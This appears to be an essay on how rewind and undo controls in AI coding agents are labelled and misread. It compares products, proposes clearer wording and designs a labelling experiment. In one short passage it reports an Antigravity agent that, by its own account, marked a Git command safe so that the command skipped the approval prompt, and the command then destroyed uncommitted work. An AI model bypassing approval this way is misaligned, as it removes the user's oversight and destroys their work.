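"Code" still covers more than Claude Code restores. *Claude Code /rewind*, a user's guide, describes "Restore code and conversation" as a "Full undo" in which both the files and the chat go back. Its writer knew the exact label but apparently still took "code" to mean all the files. A programmer would call the shop's page templates code whether the agent had deleted them with an editing tool or a shell command.

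A label that names an object can also confuse people when the agent has deleted that object. In *When a file is deleted, what do "Keep File" and "Undo File"*, a Cursor user reviewing the agent's changes could not tell whether "Keep File" would bring back a deleted file or confirm the deletion. Another user explained that "Keep File" accepts the current state, so the file stays deleted. Cursor's staff called the request for clearer labels valid and passed it on.

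The word "all" caused a more serious misunderstanding in *Agent Review "Undo all" reverts working tree on disk (destructive, not dismiss-only)*. The user expected "Undo all" to clear out-of-date items from a review list, but Cursor changed files in a different project, and Git then showed about 101 of them as deleted or modified. The user had already committed and uploaded the work, so a copy existed. Changing files in another project looks like a defect, but a label such as "Revert all listed files" would at least have made clear that the button changes files.

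### Naming whose changes the control reverses

Qoder, which makes a coding agent of the same name, describes its "Restore files only" option as reverting the file changes that Qoder made. Because the description names Qoder, the shop owner can tell that the option is not meant to undo their own spelling corrections.

But the agent deleted the templates, so an owner could reasonably count that deletion among "the agent's changes". Qoder therefore adds that a rewind mainly targets changes made through its file editing tools and may not revert those made by shell commands. "Undo the agent's file edits" is narrower, since few people would call deleting a folder an edit, though someone might still use the word for a command that rewrites fifty files. Mentioning the editing tools in the label would rule out that reading, but would help only users who know that an agent has several ways to change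 a file.

Even that wording would be slightly wrong for Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), once Claude has edited a file with its file tools, checkpoints also track later shell changes to that file. In Kiro's editor, naming the agent in the label would mislead in the other direction, because restoring a file also removes the user's own edits to it. Naming the agent best suits Copilot CLI, which skips files the user has since edited. But GitHub's *Command-line commands* summarises /undo and /rewind together as "Rewind the last turn and revert file changes", which doesn't specify whose changes are reverted.

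The table gives more exact wording for some of these labels. Nobody has tested the replacements on users.

| Product | Present wording | Possible misreading | More exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Restore code" | All code returns | "Undo Claude's file edits" |
| Copilot CLI | "revert file changes" | Every file change in the turn goes | "revert Copilot's file changes" |
| Cursor | "Keep File", on a deleted file | The file comes back | "Keep it deleted" |
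| Cursor | "Undo all", in a review | The list empties | "Revert all listed files" |
| Cursor | "Continue without reverting" | The later messages stay | "Keep files, delete later messages" |

### Why people misread buttons in the middle of a task

*Communication, Action and History* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1997) offers an explanation for why even a clear label may fail, based on the difference between acting and communicating. A shopper looking along the shelves for a certain size of tinned beans is acting and doesn't need words. To ask a member of staff for help, the shopper has to describe the tin, and usually does so clumsily.

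Undo forces a similar switch. A Word user types, clicks icons and moves things around until something goes wrong, then opens the undo menu and finds a list of words such as "typing" and "paste". The user had not been thinking about the work in those words. Dix and colleagues call this moment a breakdown, because the user has to stop working and think about what they have been doing. Their paper argues from examples and reports no experiment.

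The switch may still be hard for people who use coding agents, even though they already work in words. Their prompts describe what they want, such as a birthday offer, while a restore menu describes what the agent did, which they may not have watched in automatic mode. Claude Code's menu first lists the user's own prompts, which are easy to recognise. The next step is harder, because the owner has to work out whether "the templates are gone" is a problem with the code. An owner in a hurry will probably choose whichever option sounds closest to getting the folder back.

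Dix and colleagues note that people cope better with the switch when they can point at things. A shopper can hold up a tin, and clear labels make goods easier to talk about. Similarly, a list of the files a restore will change lets the owner check whether it includes the missing folder, which the label "code" does not.

### Options that are off by default or hidden

Replit puts its database choice under "Additional rollback options", so users who open them learn that rolling back the database is a separate choice. The default also protects data that users did not mean to replace.

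The rest of Replit's page encourages users who never open the options to think a rollback restores more than it does. It describes a checkpoint as a "complete snapshot" and compares it to a save point in a video game. The last step of the rollback instructions is to check that the files, database and conversation match the checkpoint, although by default the rollback does not touch the database. More users would see a line in the main dialog reading "Database: not included" than an option they have to look for.

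Claude Code hides the options that restore code when it has no tracked edits to revert, and Gemini CLI does the same when no code has changed. IBM Bob always shows its restore options, so that users "can always revert to any state". Hiding an option prevents users from pressing a button that would do nothing. But a missing option is easy to overlook, and a user who notices can't tell whether there is nothing to restore or the product is faulty. In Cursor, the option can be missing for either reason.

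Hiding "Restore code" also fails when a session mixes tracked edits with untracked changes. If the agent has edited the customer page and deleted the templates, the one edit makes the option appear. Word 5.1 greyed out its undo command when it would not work, and an agent could do the same and give the reason, such as "No tracked edits; the agent ran 3 commands".

### Previews of what will change

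Qoder shows the size of a restore before the user confirms it, in a line such as "Rewinding now will revert 3 files (+42 -17)", where the numbers in brackets are the lines added and deleted. Antigravity's "Confirm Undo" dialog lists each file and what will happen to it.

When Antigravity's defective undo was deleting files, the dialog correctly showed "Delete" beside them. One user still lost files twice in a day, presumably after confirming the dialog both times. The *Bug Report* asks for a comparison of each file's old and new contents, which would show more clearly what a restore removes.

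Long file lists create other problems. According to *Undo from this point is not workig for too many*, the list in Antigravity did not scroll, so a user restoring many files could not reach the confirm button. Google later wrote that it should be fixed. Even when the list scrolls, few users will read 300 file names carefully, and a restore that large is the most likely to change files they didn't expect.

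A more basic weakness is that these previews cover only what will change. If the agent edited three files and deleted forty by command, "3 files" is correct, but the owner sees no sign of the forty. Primio's *Rollback*, the documentation for an app builder, quotes a dialog warning that "All changes made after the selected checkpoint will be permanently lost". This prepares users to lose work they wanted to keep, but it could also lead them to think that a database change will be undone, when the page describes only the app's code and preview as returning to their earlier state.

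The software that runs the agent usually has the missing information, because it carried out every command. In the shop, a fuller preview could read:

| Will go back | Will stay as it is |
|---|---|
| Customer page (1 edit) | Anything changed by 2 shell commands, including "delete old templates" |
| | The published package |
| | 40 sent emails |

The program would have a record of which commands ran but not always of what they changed. If the agent had started a script called "clean up", the preview could only name the script, but that is still enough to make the owner check what it did.

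### Reports after a restore

Claude Code displays "Restored the code, but skipped N files" when it has left linked files alone. The user learns that the restore was incomplete, which many restores don't make clear. But the user can find out which files were skipped only if they turned on debug logging before the restore. Anthropic lists every reason for skipping a file in its error reference, which also covers server failures, network problems and dozens of other messages.

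The warning also counts only files that Claude Code was tracking. Claude Code never tracked the templates, so the owner sees either no warning or a number that leaves them out. An owner who has seen the warning before may take its absence as proof that everything was restored.

_Z11 wanted a report when Antigravity's undo failed. A useful report would cover commands as well as tracked files, for example "Restored 1 file. 2 commands ran after this point, and their effects may remain." This would meet Thimbleby's condition that users must know something is wrong, while the owner could still recover the folder from Git.

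### A table of scopes in the documentation

Sero's *Checkpoints and Undo*, the documentation for another tool that runs coding agents, has a table of four recovery actions. "Restore checkpoint" restores files and usually leaves the chat alone, while "Undo this turn" restores files and rewinds the chat. The documentation also lists "Files changed but chat did not rewind" as a symptom, with the probable cause that the user chose the wrong action. Sero's makers evidently expect people to confuse the two actions, and the table is there partly to clarify the names.

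Its columns cover only files and chat. The scope statement for OpenCode, a coding agent, covers the other layers. Shell commands can change databases, services, running programs and network resources, and undo does not reverse those effects. It is the clearest scope statement among the products discussed here, because the owner can look up "database" without knowing how the agent changed it.

Both texts are in the documentation, but the owner with a missing folder is looking at a menu. The table helps people who read it before they start and support staff who need something to link to.

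### Marks on each action before it runs

All the measures so far help after the agent has acted. If a mark appeared beside an action before it ran, the user would see it before the email was sent. Some products already do this for single dangerous actions. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) praises the dialog that the email service Resend shows before deleting an API key, the secret code a program uses to log in. The dialog's title names the action, its text names the key, a red label warns that the deletion can't be undone, and the user has to type "DELETE".

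In an agent, the mark could read "Rewind will not undo this". Someone has to decide which actions get it, and a model may decide badly. In *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a user asked the agent whether it had run Git commands without permission. The agent replied that it had marked a command as safe to run automatically, which skipped the approval prompt, and that the command had destroyed uncommitted work. The agent's reply is the only evidence for this explanation, and it may be wrong about the cause.

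A fixed rule would be harder to get wrong. The product could mark every shell command and call to an outside service as not covered by the restore, and leave edits unmarked. But an agent runs many harmless commands, such as tests, and users would soon stop noticing a mark that appears on all of them. Marking only commands that look dangerous could miss a deletion inside a script, as Hermes's list of commands that trigger a checkpoint can.

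Automatic mode skips the step where the user would see the mark, so the product would still have to interrupt the user for some actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends this for anything written to an outside service, and an agent that sends forty emails a year would rarely need to interrupt.

### When people do not read the text

More text helps only if users read it. *Nobody Reads your Dialog Boxes* (2008), on the design blog Ignore the Code, argues that people don't read and that designers should remove options instead of explaining them. Coding Horror's *Unnecessary Dialogs* claims that users quickly learn to click through dialogs without reading them, and supports this with a story about parents opening a spreadsheet. Both posts are practitioners' opinions. The private browsing study is better evidence, but even its best explanations helped only a little.

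That favours short labels over long dialogs, with the surprising fact first. Users are more likely to notice "Deleted templates will not return" than the same exception in the last line of a paragraph about editing tools.

Some losses come from misplaced clicks rather than misread labels. In *Undo All in multi-file edits is too easy to trigger*, a Cursor user lost code by clicking "Undo All", which is next to "Keep All". *Undo All confirmation* describes the button as two millimetres from the chat box, and one user in the thread lost more than an hour's work by missing the box. Users in both threads ask for a confirmation dialog, but moving the button would prevent more of these accidents than any change of wording.

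*Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, from A List Apart, proposes replacing warnings with undo. Its example is Gmail, which deletes an email at once, offers an undo link, and then keeps the message in the trash. A restore could likewise run immediately and then offer "Undo this restore". Replit can offer that because it keeps the later checkpoints, but Copilot CLI discards them, so it needs the warning. Edmund, who chose the wrong button in Cursor's dialog, asked for something similar: he wanted Cursor to keep both versions and let users compare them. Keeping both versions lets a user recover from a misread button in a few seconds.

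None of this helps a user who thinks a restore brought back more than it did. An undo link after the restore lets the owner return to the birthday offer, but the templates are missing whether or not the owner uses it.

### When the text goes out of date

The warning left over from Copilot CLI's old design shows that precise text can become false when a product changes. It matched the steps below it in the older edition of GitHub's page, but in the newer edition GitHub changed the steps and not the warning. The label "rewind" was vague enough to be true of both designs.

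Names in the code can also become outdated. The Agent SDK field "skippedLinks" gives the number of files a rewind skipped. According to Anthropic, it now counts every skipped path, including files whose backup Claude Code cannot read safely, so a programmer who relies on the name may wrongly assume that every skipped path was a link.

Pages about the same feature can also differ in tone. Google's reference page for Gemini CLI states that a rewind does not undo manual edits or changes made through the shell, while Google's *Manage sessions and history* introduces the feature under "How to rewind time" and compares it to Ctrl+Z "for your workflow".

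A preview computed from the saved copies updates automatically when the makers change what the product saves, whereas somebody has to remember to update written exclusions. This is a good reason to prefer previews, although Antigravity's defect shows that the code behind a preview needs testing too.

### Restoring more instead of renaming

Renaming "Rewind" to "Undo the agent's file edits" would give the owner a better idea of what the control does, but it would not recover the templates. A restore that covered more than those edits would bring them back.

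*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a case where the wider scope mattered. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalogue of test images. Six of the test files were damaged on purpose, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images.

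An agent that carried on made new files whose contents did not match the originals. Restarting the task recovered the originals but threw away the finished repairs. AgentRewind went back to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. It also kept a note of what the wrong setting had done. Because a program had overwritten the files, a record of the agent's own edits would not have included the damage. The researchers chose this single case, and no user had to interpret a label in it.

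Widening the scope of a restore has drawbacks. Restoring the whole workspace also discards the owner's spelling correction, and no scope can include the forty emails. As the exceptions become rarer, users may also stop expecting them, as Dix and colleagues feared would happen with an undo that works 99 per cent of the time.

For files, though, restoring the whole project would probably help users more than giving a narrower restore a better label. The wider scope is also easier to name. "Restore all files in this project, including your own edits" is long for a button, but users can understand it without knowing what an editing tool is. A narrower scope is harder to label clearly because it depends on the agent's internal tools, whereas users can see the project folder.

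### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test the labels, researchers would have to assign them at random and keep everything else the same. Four groups of people would use an agent with an invented name, so that nobody could rely on experience with Cursor or Claude Code. In every group the control would do exactly one thing, which is to reverse the edits the agent made with its editing tools, and only its label would differ:

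- "Rewind"
- "Restore checkpoint"
- "Undo the agent's file edits"
- "Undo the agent's file edits", with a preview of what will and won't go back

Programmers and people who build apps without programming would go into the groups separately, so that each label gets the same mix.

Each participant would first do a short practice task, in which the agent edits a page and runs a harmless command that creates a log file. They would then use the control once, which would return the page to its earlier state but leave the log file in place. The preview would list both results. This practice matters most for the preview, since people can't learn from it if they have never opened it.

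In the main task, the agent would work on a copy of the online shop and ask to run a clean-up script. The participant could read that the script deletes old files. Before approving it, they could save a copy of the project, which would take half a minute. They would know that the owner might later ask for anything that was in the project at the start, and that they would earn a bonus if they could supply it. The researchers would record whether the participant saved a copy.

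The researchers would wait until then, before the script runs, to ask which layers would return if the participant used the control now: the edited page, the files deleted by command, the participant's own edits in another file, the database, the published page, the emails and the conversation. Asking earlier would remind participants of the risks and lead some of them to save a copy. Asking after the script had run would let them check the folder. The list includes the edited page, which the control does restore, because otherwise a label that made people distrust the control altogether would look like a success.

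Finally, the script would delete the templates, and every participant would use the control. The researchers would record how many participants noticed that the folder was still missing. The preview should help most with noticing this.

The number of participants depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60 per cent of people who see "Rewind" wrongly expect the deleted files to return, and 45 per cent of those who see a more exact label do. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed in each group:

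$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, are 0.60 and 0.45. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people per group.

The researchers would want to test each of the other versions against "Rewind", and the exact label with its preview against the same label without one. Each of these four comparisons adds a chance of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent significance level by four, which raises *z*₁ to about 2.50.

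| Difference to detect | Per group, one comparison | Per group, corrected for four | All four groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, 60% against 45% | 170 | 240 | 970 |
| Wrong answers, 60% against 50% | 380 | 550 | 2,190 |
| Wrong answers, 60% against 55% | 1,530 | 2,170 | 8,700 |
| Saved a copy, 20% against 30% | 290 | 410 | 1,650 |

The figures are rounded to the nearest ten. The percentages are guesses, so a small pilot study should come first. The private browsing study had about 35 people per disclosure, too few to detect most differences of this size. An experiment on checkpoint labels with groups of similar size would probably be inconclusive.

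If the exact label reduced wrong answers but people did not save copies more often, makers would do better to widen the checkpoint's scope than to rely on the label. If only the preview reduced wrong answers, renaming the control would not by itself be worth the confusion. The design could not show whether a preview would work equally well under "Rewind". Testing that would take a fifth group of about 240 people (the corrected size in the table's first row) and a few more people in every group to allow for the extra comparison.

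Volunteers working on an invented shop have less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the share who save a copy may be different among real users. The researchers could also ask participants the same questions again after a month of ordinary restores that brought back everything they expected. Drivers tended to forget cruise control limits they had never encountered on the road, and a label that works on the first day may likewise no longer work after a month.
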